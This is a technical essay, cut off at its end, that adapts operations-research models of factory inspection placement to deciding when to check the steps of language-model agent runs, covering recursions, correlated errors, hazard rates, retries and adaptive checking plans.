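# Where Serial-Production Inspection Models Fail for Language-Model Agent Runs

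## The factory inspection model and what it assumes

The inspection allocation problem belongs to operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, transport networks and other organised systems. A manufacturer makes a product in several stages, any of which may spoil it. An inspector posted after a stage can catch a spoiled item before the factory spends more work on it, but inspectors cost money, so the manufacturer has to decide where to post them. Researchers have published mathematical answers since the early 1960s, and *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) classified 58 papers from the four decades that followed.

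A language-model agent works through a task by opening files, running commands, reading the output and choosing its next action, often over dozens of steps. A wrong step early on can spoil everything the agent builds on it, but each check takes computing time or a person's attention. The agent's builder must therefore decide when to check, much as a factory planner must. Whether the factory models give the right answer for agents depends on whether five assumptions hold: that errors are independent, that defects stay until an inspector removes them, that defects are visible as soon as a stage makes them, that inspectors' mistakes are unrelated to workers' mistakes, and that inspection leaves later work unchanged.

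### The serial line and its costs

The simplest layout is the serial line, where every item passes through the same N stages in the same order. Stage j costs c(j) per item. An item that arrives at stage j sound leaves it sound with probability p(j) and otherwise leaves it defective. The manufacturer may put an inspection station after any stage j, at a cost of v(j) per item inspected.

*A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) lists four options for a factory when a station finds a defective item. The factory can rework the item by sending it back to an earlier stage, repair it and pass it on at a lower grade, replace it with a good one, or scrap it. All four cost something, and scrapping costs more the later it happens, because the factory loses the work already put into the item.

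A defect that no station catches reaches the customer, at a cost D. For a Hewlett-Packard circuit-board plant, *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997) includes in D the costs of field repair, analysis of the returned board and lost customer goodwill.

Inspecting after every stage catches each defect before the factory wastes work on it, but the inspections may cost more than they save. Inspecting only at the end keeps inspection costs low, but an item spoiled at stage 1 still goes through every later stage. An early paper, *On the Optimum Location of Checking Stations*, describes the same tradeoff in terms of distance. Items move along a route, and an item that becomes imperfect incurs a cost that grows with the distance to the next station.

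### Inspect everything or nothing

A manufacturer can choose what fraction of items to inspect at each stage, from none to all of them. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) looked for the cheapest combination of these fractions. Adulbhan (1968), in *Economic Design of Multistage Systems for Screening Inspection by Attributes*, describes their model as a line where material moves at a constant rate and items found defective are scrapped. The scrap cost at a stage is all the manufacturing cost up to that point plus any cost of disposal.

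The cheapest inspection plan is provably an extreme point, or corner, of the set of possible plans, so each stage gets either full inspection or none. This holds both when the manufacturer must meet a fixed quality target and when each outgoing defect carries a fixed cost.

In the fixed-cost case, any plan with partial inspection can be changed into one that inspects all or none of the items after each stage, at no extra cost. If only the fraction inspected after one stage varies, the inspection cost there rises linearly with that fraction, while the number of defective items that get through, and the later costs they cause, fall linearly. The total cost is therefore a straight line in that fraction, so it is lowest at 0 or 1. The fraction can be moved to the cheaper end without raising the cost, and the same change can then be made at each of the other stages in turn.

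Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, credits White with the matching result for defects the factory can repair, and expects the fixed cost of setting up a station to reinforce the conclusion. Trippi also thinks the conclusion would relieve production managers, since full inspection at intermediate stages already seemed common in industry.

### The recursion

With all-or-nothing inspection, each of N stages has two options, so there are 2^N possible plans, which means 1,024 plans for ten stages and more than a billion for thirty. Dynamic programming avoids listing them all by solving each smaller part of the problem once and reusing the answers. It is the most common method in the 58 papers that Mandroli and colleagues classified, and 23 of them use it.

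The method works so well here because an item that has just passed a perfect inspection is certainly sound, so what happens to it next depends only on where it passed. Penn and Raviv (2004), in *Optimizing the Quality Control Station Configuration*, therefore track only the position of the last station as they move along the line.

Write q(i, j) for the probability that an item sound after stage i is still sound after stage j. With independent stages this is a product:

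q(i, j) = p(i+1) × p(i+2) × … × p(j)

Write C(i, j) for the expected cost of everything between a station after stage i and the next station, after stage j, including the inspection at j. Write F(j) for the lowest expected cost of getting an item past a station after stage j. Then F(0) = 0, and for every later stage

F(j) = min over i < j of { F(i) + C(i, j) }

In words: try every possible position i for the previous station, add the cheapest way of reaching i to the cost of the stretch from i to j, and keep the smallest sum. The end of the line needs one more comparison, because the manufacturer may leave the last stretch uninspected and risk delivering a defect:

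Total = min over i ≤ N of { F(i) + c(i+1) + … + c(N) + D × (1 − q(i, N)) }

Choosing i = N puts a station at the very end, where no stage remains and no defect escapes.

The rule for bad items decides the form of C(i, j). Suppose the factory reworks, and a rejected item goes back to where it last passed and through the same stages again. One attempt costs c(i+1) + … + c(j) + v(j) and succeeds with probability q(i, j). Attempts are independent, so it takes 1/q(i, j) of them on average, and

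C(i, j) = (c(i+1) + … + c(j) + v(j)) / q(i, j)

Suppose instead that the factory scraps items found defective, as in the models of Lindsay and Bishop and of Penn and Raviv. Only the share q(0, i) of the items that started is still on the line after station i, so the stretch from i to j costs q(0, i) × (c(i+1) + … + c(j) + v(j)) per item started. The factor q(0, i) also applies to the last, uninspected stretch. Penn and Raviv add the cost of holding items in queues, which doesn't change the structure.

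The same calculation can be treated as a shortest-route problem. Each possible station is a point on a map, C(i, j) is the length of the road from i to j, and the cheapest plan is the shortest route from one end of the map to the other. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* takes this approach for defects that arise independently at each stage with known probabilities. *Optimal Test Point Selection for Sequential Manufacturing Processes* (Garey, 1972) lets the cost of a test depend on where the last test took place, which changes only the road lengths. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of stages, so a computer can easily handle a line with several hundred.

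### Inspectors who make mistakes

Real inspectors can pass a defective item (a miss) or reject a sound one (a false alarm). Of the 58 papers in the survey by Mandroli and colleagues, 32 assume neither mistake happens, and 19 allow for both.

Mistakes spoil the clean slate. After an imperfect inspection a passed item is only more likely to be sound than before, so the position of the last station no longer says everything that matters. The calculation has to carry a probability instead. Let x be the probability that the item is sound when it reaches the station, m the miss rate (the probability that the inspection passes a defective item) and a the false-alarm rate. If the item passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is sound:

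x′ = x(1 − a) / ( x(1 − a) + (1 − x)m )

When m = 0, x′ equals 1, which is the clean-slate case. When x = 0.77, m = 0.2 and there are no false alarms, x′ is about 0.94.

Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, solved the allocation problem for imperfect inspection. They proved that the lowest expected cost of finishing the line is a piecewise linear and concave function at every stage, meaning that its graph is made of straight pieces that bend only downwards. The best policy at a stage is usually a simple threshold between the states in which to inspect and those in which to let the item through. Eppen and Hurst found that this does not hold in general, because inspecting and skipping each have a concave cost curve and two such curves can cross more than once. The best choice may therefore switch from one to the other and back.

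Chevalier and Wein built a recursion of this type for Hewlett-Packard. They tracked the expected number of defects on a board rather than the probability that it was sound. At each test stage the plant compares the cost of testing with the cost of skipping the test. Skipping carries forward every defect present, along with any that only become detectable at the next stage. Testing costs a fee plus a repair bill for every defect found and every false alarm, and carries forward only the defects missed. A false alarm costs as much as a real defect in their model, because technicians must rule out every possible cause before they can call a reading false.

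These models represent an inspector only as a pair of error rates. Mandroli and colleagues point out that the literature therefore does not distinguish human inspectors from automatic devices. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* adds a distinction between "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, and "erratic" ones, whose performance varies at random.

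### From stages to steps

Applying the factory model to agents requires some terms. An agent run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task, where each step is an action and its result. The harness is the software around the language model that runs its tools, assembles the text it sees and schedules checks. An error, called a defect in factories, is a wrong step or the wrong state it leaves behind. A check examines the work so far and either passes or rejects it. The verifier is whatever performs the check, whether a test suite, a program, a person or another language model.

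| Factory line | Agent run | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Step | j, at cost c(j) |
| Condition of the item | Files, notes and partial answer so far | sound or not |
| Defect | Error | probability 1 − p(j) at step j |
| Inspection station | Check | after step j, at cost v(j) |
| Inspector | Verifier | miss rate m, false-alarm rate a |
| Rework | Redoing the steps since the last passed check | part of C(i, j) |
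| Defect that reaches the customer | Wrong result delivered | D |

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) compares a model's reasoning to a production line. The condition of the workpiece corresponds to the partial solution, the machine setting to the next reasoning step, and the final inspection to whether the final answer is correct. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the person supervising an agent. Confirming every step is so tedious that the user might as well do the job by hand, while confirming only at the end means that one early mistake can force a complete restart. The researchers watched eight people supervise agents and found a common sequence of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing, which a factory would call inspection followed by rework. They compare the timing of these confirmations to inspection intervals in engineering, but consider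 the user's burden as well as money.

A machine shop can't put metal back on a part drilled in the wrong place, but an agent harness can save a copy of the files and notes whenever a check passes and restore that copy after a rejection. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this policy, in which the harness verifies every k steps and rolls a rejected segment back to the last accepted checkpoint. The model of a production line with rework and perfect inspection is therefore the natural starting point for agents.

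### A ten-step run

In an example run of ten steps, each step costs 1 and goes wrong with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The hazard, meaning the probability that a step goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right, is therefore 0.05 at every step. A perfect check costs 2, and after a rejection the agent redoes every step since the last passed check.

Without any check, the run costs 10 and all ten steps come out right with probability 0.95^10, or 59.9%. With a check at the end, every delivered result is right, so only the cost can vary. Each attempt at a segment of s steps and its check costs s + 2 and passes with probability 0.95^s, so the segment costs (s + 2)/0.95^s on average.

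| Checks after steps | Cost if nothing goes wrong | Expected cost of repeated steps and checks | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 and 10 | 14 | 4.1 | 18.1 |
| 4 and 10 | 14 | 4.2 | 18.2 |
| 3, 6 and 10 | 16 | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 20 | 2.2 | 22.2 |
| Every step | 30 | 1.6 | 31.6 |

The recursion finds the optimum without trying all 512 plans that end in a check. It gives F(5) = 7/0.95^5 = 9.05, since any check inside the first five steps would add more than it saves. For F(10) it compares, among others, a single stretch from the start (20.0), a previous check after step 4 (7.37 + 10.88 = 18.2) and a previous check after step 5 (9.05 + 9.05 = 18.1), which is the lowest. A single segment is best for up to seven steps, and from eight steps on a check in the middle lowers the total.

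Moving the middle check by one step barely changes the total cost. Trippi, running a computer model of a production line on example data in 1968, also found that placing stations less than optimally changed the total cost of quality fairly little. Checking far too often is more expensive. A check after every step costs 13.5 more than the optimum, while a single check at the end costs 1.9 more.

Whether to check at all depends on D, the damage done by a wrong result. A run without checks has an expected cost of 10 + 0.401 × D, which is the lowest of any plan when D is below about 20.2. Above that, checking after steps 5 and 10 has the lowest expected cost, however large D becomes.

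The benefit of checking at step 5 also depends on the saved copy. If a rejection at step 10 sent the agent back to step 1, as scrapping a part sends a factory back to raw material, reaching step 5 with a passed check would still cost 9.05, but each failure in the second half would waste that 9.05 too. The whole run would cost (9.05 + 7)/0.95^5 = 20.7, more than the 20.0 for a single check at the end.

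For equal steps and equal spacing, Zhao and colleagues give the cost as a formula. With n steps, a check of relative cost v after every k steps, and step error ε, it is

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + v) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

The best spacing is k* = ½(√(v² + 4v/β) − v), where β = −ln(1 − ε). For the ten-step run, k* is 5.3 steps, and the nearest spacing that divides ten evenly is 5. When checks take little work and errors are rare, the formula approaches √(v/ε), a square-root rule that engineers already knew from deciding how often to save the state of long computations in case of a crash.

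The step error of 0.05 is close to one that Zhao and colleagues measured. On chains of 16 arithmetic steps with very large numbers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a step wrong with probability 0.049. They used a program that checked the work without mistakes, counted each check as one model call, and predicted a total of 24.4 calls for checking every four steps. The measured total was 24.2. They also counted each check as 4 and as 16 calls, and in all three cases the spacing that the formula picked gave the lowest measured total. This is good evidence for the formula on a task where the steps are alike and the check is perfect by design.

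### The five assumptions

The factory literature states most of its assumptions openly. Penn and Raviv number theirs, which include independent failures, error-free inspection and stations that can detect any earlier defect. Adulbhan assumes that later operations never remove a defect and that inspection neither creates nor removes one, and names the first assumption as one to relax in later research. Trippi takes the manufacturing process as given and assumes it stays the same while an inspection policy is in force. Chevalier and Wein mention that testing may help a plant learn and improve its process, but leave that benefit out of their calculation.

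1. **Errors are independent.** Whether one step goes wrong has no bearing on whether any other step, or any repetition of the same step, goes wrong. The recursion uses this twice: to write q(i, j) as a product of single-step probabilities, and to put the average number of attempts at 1/q(i, j).

2. **Errors persist.** Once a step has gone wrong, the work stays wrong until a check rejects it and the agent redoes the step. This is why 1 − q(i, j), the probability that at least one step since the last check went wrong, can also serve as the probability that the work is wrong at step j.

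3. **Errors are visible when made.** A check after step j can detect every error made in steps 1 to j. The recursion needs this to start afresh from F(i), as if work that passed a check at step i were entirely sound, and to offer every step as an equally good place for the next check.

4. **The verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's.** A verifier errs, if it errs at all, at a fixed miss rate and a fixed false-alarm rate, whatever led the worker astray and whatever other checks have concluded. In the basic recursion both rates are zero and drop out of C(i, j); with imperfect inspection they are the constants m and a in the formula for x′.

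5. **Checks leave later work unchanged.** Each step has the same cost and the same probability of success whether or not a check came before it, and whatever that check reported. This is why c(j) and p(j) depend only on the step and not on the plan, and why the recursion can simply add C(i, j) to F(i).

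## Errors that are correlated rather than independent

When errors are correlated, the product q(i, j) in the factory recursion is fairly easy to correct, but the retry count, 1/q(i, j), is harder. A checking plan based on the wrong retry count can cost many times what the recursion predicts.

### Where the dependence comes from

Some runs are harder than others from start to finish, as researchers see when they give one agent the same task several times. METR, a research organisation that measures which tasks AI agents can complete, has published tens of thousands of such runs. If only luck and task length mattered, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would end in all successes or all failures. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the actual share is 83%, a count taken from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by Nguyen and Fithian (2026). Nguyen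 and Fithian call the usual independence assumption "certainly wrong" and give each pairing of an AI with a task its own success probability.

Coding runs show a similar pattern. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of runs in which models repeated tasks. Only 22% to 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure. That figure depends partly on how many attempts each pair got, since a few attempts can easily miss a possible outcome. But success rates can differ sharply between tasks. One agent solved one task from the Django web framework nine times out of ten and another task only once.

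An error can also cause the next one. An agent that misreads a file will write its later edits to fit the misreading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when GPT-4 edits code through the *SWE-agent* harness, its edits eventually succeed 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Task difficulty may explain part of the drop, because hard tasks produce more failed edits and also make the next edit harder. In step-by-step measurements, covered in the next section, a step is 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

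Finally, a retry comes from the same model reading much the same text, so it may repeat the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language models at points where a particular tool call fails. Once the failed call and its error message were in the context, the models reproduced that exact call on 19% of items, against 0% before. (A verifier built from the same model may share the mistake too, which is a separate problem.)

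Builders need to know why an agent's errors are correlated. If the cause is a mistake in the agent's context, the harness may remove it by clearing that context, but restarting doesn't make a hard task easier.

### Why step accuracies do not multiply

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a single fair coin. An agent takes two steps, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives a success rate of 1/4 for the run, but the true rate is 1/2. If instead step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds.

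For two steps the correction is exact. Write r(1) and r(2) for the average accuracies of the steps and ρ for the correlation between their outcomes, which runs from −1 to 1. Then

P(both right) = r(1) r(2) + ρ × √(r(1)(1 − r(1))) × √(r(2)(1 − r(2)))

With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary product, and the two coin cases are ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. Two steps that are each 95% accurate, with a correlation of 0.3, are both correct 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.25% if they were independent. This small difference grows with the length of the run.

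The factory model can survive this, because its p(j) already assumes that the item arrived at the stage sound. Multiplying conditional probabilities of this kind gives the exact probability that a whole stretch is right, whatever the dependence between steps. Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, makes this point about production lines and drops independence as an assumption about an item's first trip down the line. The mistake lies in using r(k), the accuracy of step k averaged over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. Lin and colleagues give the size of the difference:

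p(k) − r(k) = ρ(k) × √(r(k)(1 − r(k))) × √((1 − R(k−1)) / R(k−1))

The accuracy of step k in runs with no earlier errors differs from its average accuracy over all runs, p(k), by ρ(k) × √(p(k)(1−p(k))) × √((1−R(k−1))/R(k−1)). R(k−1) is the probability that every step before k was right, and ρ(k) is the correlation between step k being right and all the earlier ones being right. The last factor is 1 when half the runs are still free of errors and 3 when a tenth are, so even a weak correlation can make a large difference late in a long run. If ρ(k) is positive at every step, the product of average accuracies understates how reliable the run is. The sum of the sizes of these differences over all steps is an upper limit on the error in that product. Over 20 steps with a 10% chance of a first error at each step, the limit reaches 1 at a correlation of about 0.13, and beyond that it is useless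 because the error in a probability can't exceed 1.

Lin and colleagues measured all this on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of 134 games, with at most 50 steps per episode. It succeeded in 51.4% of the episodes and took 33.5 steps on average. ALFWorld comes with a hand-written expert planner that can compute the remaining route to the goal from any state, and the researchers counted a step as correct if it did not make that route longer.

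| Steps | Product of average step accuracies | Measured probability that every step was correct | Gap | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.132 | 0.233 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.135 | 0.757 |

At 50 steps, the true figure is about twice the product. The agent played each game about four times, so Lin and colleagues could separate the difficulty of a game from other causes. The correlation was 0.079 across all episodes and 0.035 within repeated plays of the same game, so a good part of it came from some games being harder. They attribute the rest to errors that propagate, but it could also come from runs that started badly for some other reason, which repeating the game does not control for.

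The size of the correlation depends heavily on what counts as a correct step. The researchers tried three definitions and repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model that succeeded in 31.7% of its episodes. They discarded 96 of that model's 512 episodes because the planner took too long.

| A step is correct if | Qwen3.5-9B: correlation within a game (95% interval) | Llama-3.1-8B: correlation within a game (95% interval) |
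|---|---|---|
| it does not lengthen the remaining route | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| the environment allows the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| it makes real progress | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The most lenient definition accepts about 96% of Llama's steps, which leaves too few errors to correlate. The stricter definitions give clear positive correlations for both models. But when the researchers had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, the correlation was near zero in three of four conditions and only 0.089 in the fourth, where arithmetic problems shared one context. Steps become dependent mainly when later steps use earlier results.

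The planner also shows where each ALFWorld episode first went wrong, which was about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models reported more than 84% confidence in the action they took at that step, so their confidence would have been a poor trigger for a check. In about 60% of these episodes, the agent later got its remaining route back to the length it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of them succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama, which the researchers attribute to the steps spent undoing the error.

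### The half-life debate

A related argument concerns whether agents become more or less likely to fail as tasks get longer. METR times people on each of its tasks and reports an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate then halves with every extra horizon's worth of work, as a radioactive sample does with each half-life. With horizon h, the success rate on a task of t minutes is

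S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The constant-hazard model multiplies success rates across steps, as the serial-production model does, but makes the steps very small. Doubling a task's length squares the predicted success rate because the agent faces the same risk twice. The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts.

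In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes that adds one parameter, k:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

In the Weibull model, s sets the timescale and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls with time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, and gave up the constant hazard. The change matters most for high reliability. An agent with a one-hour horizon could do tasks of about 52 seconds with 99% success under the constant hazard, but only about 3 seconds with k = 0.6. Ord also warned that the log-logistic curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher,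 so the true horizon is highly uncertain.

If each agent became safer as it went along, a harness should check often at the beginning and less often later. But a falling hazard in the data doesn't show that any single run gets safer. Ord had already suggested another explanation in a footnote to the 2025 paper, that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of work.

Suppose the average step error in the ten-step run is still 5%, but 90% of runs are easy, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and 10% are hard, with a 41% chance (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%). Each run's hazard is constant, but the average hazard among runs with no errors so far falls from 5.0% at step 1 to 3.5% at step 2, 1.6% at step 5 and 1.0% at step 10, because most hard runs go wrong early, leaving mostly easy ones.

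Zhao proves that METR's curves generally can't determine how the hazard changes within a task. A log-logistic curve with slope parameter β of at most 1 is exactly what a mixture of tasks with constant hazards would produce, but it is also compatible with hazards that rise within each task. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard and only difficulty varied, fitting a Weibull curve gave k = 0.53, which would look like a steep decline in the hazard.

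Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate changes within a task or only differs between tasks. Suppose a task has a constant failure rate z per minute. One run of t minutes succeeds with probability e^(−zt), and two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2zt), the same as one run on a task twice as long. This stays true after averaging over tasks with different z, as long as the mix of difficulties doesn't change with length. So if failure rates are constant within tasks, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by exactly one doubling of task length. The shift is larger if the failure rate falls during a task and smaller if it rises.

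Zhao applied this test to METR's two public data releases and found no model whose 95% interval indicated a falling hazard. In the earlier release, the intervals for all five of the strongest models indicated a rising one. The later release was less clear. Three of the five strong models that allowed a comparison between separate batches of runs also had intervals that indicated a rising hazard, but none of the ten strong models did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human attempts. A shift below one doubling could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The method assumes that repeated runs of one task are independent apart from its difficulty, so a shared fault within a batch would make hazards appear to rise. Settling the matter would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths. For now, the data give harness designers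 no good reason to concentrate checks at the start of every run.

### The ten-step run with easy and hard runs

The mixture changes the costs as well as the hazard. Suppose a run keeps its type through every retry. Without checks, all ten steps are correct in 81.4% of runs, up from 59.9% with independent errors, because the errors are concentrated in a few runs. Checked runs, however, become much more expensive.

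| Checks after steps | Easy run | Hard run | Average | Average if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.3 | 2,347.8 | 246.7 | 20.0 |
| 5 and 10 | 14.7 | 195.8 | 32.8 | 18.1 |
| 3, 6 and 10 | 16.6 | 98.2 | 24.7 | 19.0 |
| 2, 4, 7 and 10 | 18.5 | 71.7 | 23.8 | 20.5 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 20.4 | 57.5 | 24.1 | 22.2 |
| Every step | 30.3 | 50.8 | 32.4 | 31.6 |

The two-check plan, which was best for independent errors, now costs 32.8, slightly more than checking after every step. A hard run gets through a five-step segment 7% of the time and needs 14 attempts on average, so hard runs, which are a tenth of all runs, account for 60% of the plan's cost. The best fixed plan now has four checks, with segments of 2, 2, 3 and 3 steps.

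Measuring the hazards more carefully would make things worse. If a builder measured the conditional error rate at every step, which falls from 5.0% to 1.0%, and put the results into the recursion, the probability of a clean run would be correct, at 81.4%. The recursion would then place a single check at the end and predict a cost of 12/0.814, or 14.7. The actual average cost is 246.7, because a hard run needs almost 200 attempts to get ten steps right in a row. Raviv's conditional probabilities are valid on a first pass, but the basic model also assumes that reworked items succeed as often as new ones, whereas a run that has just failed is more likely to be a hard one.

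For a fixed plan, the number of attempts should be the average of 1/q over the types of run, instead of 1 divided by the average q. For the first five steps, this changes the number from 1.16 to 2.35. C(i, j) then depends only on the positions i and j again, and the recursion finds the four-check plan. The order of the segments doesn't matter, because every run eventually passes every check, so each segment has the same mix of easy and hard runs. By contrast, a hazard that fell within each run would favour shorter segments at the start.

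Concentrated errors also weaken the case for checking at all. A wrong result must now do about 74 in damage, up from about 20.2, before any fixed plan with checks does better than leaving the run unchecked.

### When the retry repeats the mistake

Hard runs make retries less useful because something about the task or the run is difficult. A failed attempt can also make the next one worse simply by staying in the agent's context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this with two success probabilities: p₀ for the first attempt and p₁ for each later attempt, which has the failure in its context. The probability of succeeding within K attempts is

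P = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1))

The average number of attempts is then 1 + (1 − p₀)/p₁, which equals the factory's 1/q only if p₁ = p₀. This average can go straight into C(i, j), because the formula still depends only on where the segment begins and ends.

Suppose that in the ten-step run with independent errors, the step error rate rises from 5% to 15% on a retry, and the harness removes the failed attempts once the segment passes. The cost of the two-check plan then rises from 18.1 to 21.1, and the best plan has three checks, with segments of 3, 3 and 4 steps, at a cost of 20.5. The 15% figure is only an illustration, but any rise in the error rate on retries favours shorter segments, because they are less likely to need a retry.

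Clearing the context before a retry brings p₁ back towards p₀, and *Why Retrying Fails* proves that this strictly reduces the number of attempts needed. *Feedback That Backfires* describes a narrower remedy that adds no overhead, in which the software that generates the model's output blocks strings that have already failed. Neither remedy helps when the model makes the same mistake from a clean start.

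Some tasks may be so hard that no number of retries is enough. If an agent solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Over a whole set of problems, the expected fraction still unsolved can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens exactly when enough of the problems have success probabilities close to zero. If the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved fraction falls as k^(−b). When b is 1 or less, the average of 1/p is infinite, so a harness that retries until the check passes has an infinite expected number of attempts. It needs a retry limit and somewhere to send tasks that reach it, such as a stronger model or a person.

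### Process control and plans that react to results

Factories have a similar problem when a machine goes out of adjustment and spoils one item after another. Raviv describes two complementary branches of operations research that address defects. Inspection allocation deals with random defects and is valid only while the process is "under statistical control", meaning that the machines behave normally. Process control is used to detect a change in a machine's behaviour from the dependence between successive results.

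An agent harness that treats a rejection only as a reason to redo some steps is ignoring what process control would learn from it. In the mixture example, a new run has a 10% chance of being hard. If the check at step 5 rejects the work, Bayes' rule gives

P(hard | rejected) = 0.1 × 0.929 / (0.1 × 0.929 + 0.9 × 0.049) = 68%

where 0.929 and 0.049 are the probabilities that a hard run and an easy run go wrong in the first five steps. A second rejection raises the figure to almost 98%. If the work passes the first time, the probability falls to 0.8%, and the rest of the run hardly needs checking before the end.

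The harness can use this information if the plan is allowed to change. Chevalier and Wein mention a 1992 study by Villalobos and colleagues of a dynamic version of the inspection problem, where the decision to inspect an item at one stage can depend on what inspectors found at earlier stages. For agents, the recursion then has to carry b, the current probability that the run is hard, along with the position i of the last passed check. Write V(i, b) for the lowest expected cost of finishing from there:

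V(i, b) = min over j > i of { c(i+1) + … + c(j) + v(j) + P(pass) × V(j, b after a pass) + P(reject) × V(i, b after a rejection) }

This resembles the calculation for imperfect inspectors, which also tracks a probability, but here the uncertainty is about the run rather than the work it produced.

Even a crude rule of this kind lowers the average cost. Suppose the harness plans checks after steps 5 and 10 but switches to checking every step as soon as one check rejects the work. Easy runs then cost 15.8 on average and hard runs 56.4, for an overall average of 19.9, compared with 23.8 for the best fixed plan. If the type of each run were known in advance, the overall average could fall to 17.0.

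If the difficulty lies in the agent's context and not in the task, a better option is to retry with a cleared context, starting from the saved files. Suppose each such retry has a fresh 90% chance of being easy. The original two-check plan then costs only 15.6, less than with independent errors, because a rejection usually discards a hard run. If the task itself is hard, clearing the context doesn't help and the plan still costs 32.8. The builder can find out which case applies by running the same tasks repeatedly from a clean start and checking whether the same tasks keep failing.

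When errors spread from one step to the next, a model has to track the agent's current state. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, sort the steps of recorded runs into a few states, such as planning or reading a tool's result, and count how often each state leads to each other state, to success or to failure. The result is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Tran-Truong and Le also test whether the previous state matters, and advise against using the chain where it does. On seven controlled sets of traces, the chain's predicted success rates by number of steps were within 0.053 of those in runs not used to fit it. They leave raw runs from standard agent benchmarks to future work. Their formulas for repeated trials assume that the trials are independent, so the chain does not solve the problem of mistakes repeated across trials.

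A harness might also try to recognise a bad run from its behaviour before any check fails, but this works poorly early in the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored predictors by the probability that they rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor that used only each model's past failure rate on each task scored as high as 0.945 on comparisons between runs of different tasks. On comparisons between runs of the same task by the same model, early predictors that used the run's behaviour scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping bad runs early was worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93.

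Task difficulty is much easier to predict. In one of the collections, the task's subject area and difficulty rating alone gave a score of 0.826 before the agent had done anything. A harness can therefore set the starting value of b separately for each task, plan closer checks for tasks that look hard, and revise b as the results come in.

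## Agents that repair their own earlier mistakes

A misplaced hole in a metal part stays there until an inspector finds it, so the factory recursion can treat the probability that some step went wrong as the probability that the work is wrong now. An agent, however, can correct its own earlier mistakes. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows a run in which a model had to cap a customer's spending at the equivalent of 20,000 Chinese yuan. The model entered 20,000 in a field that takes US dollars, noticed the mistake in its next round of reasoning, and changed the entry to 2,857.14. A check after the first action would have rejected the work and prompted a correction that the agent was about to make anyway.

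If agents often repair their own earlier mistakes, the inspection model's recursion overstates how many errors reach the end of a run and places more checks in the middle than the run needs.

### What counts as self-repair

Self-repair is an agent's correction of its own earlier error without an outside check. A step includes the result of its action, so an agent repairs its own work when it reads an error message and fixes the error, or runs a test of its own choosing and fixes what the test exposes. A correction made after a verifier's rejection is not self-repair, because the harness's check prompted it and the recursion already counts it as rework.

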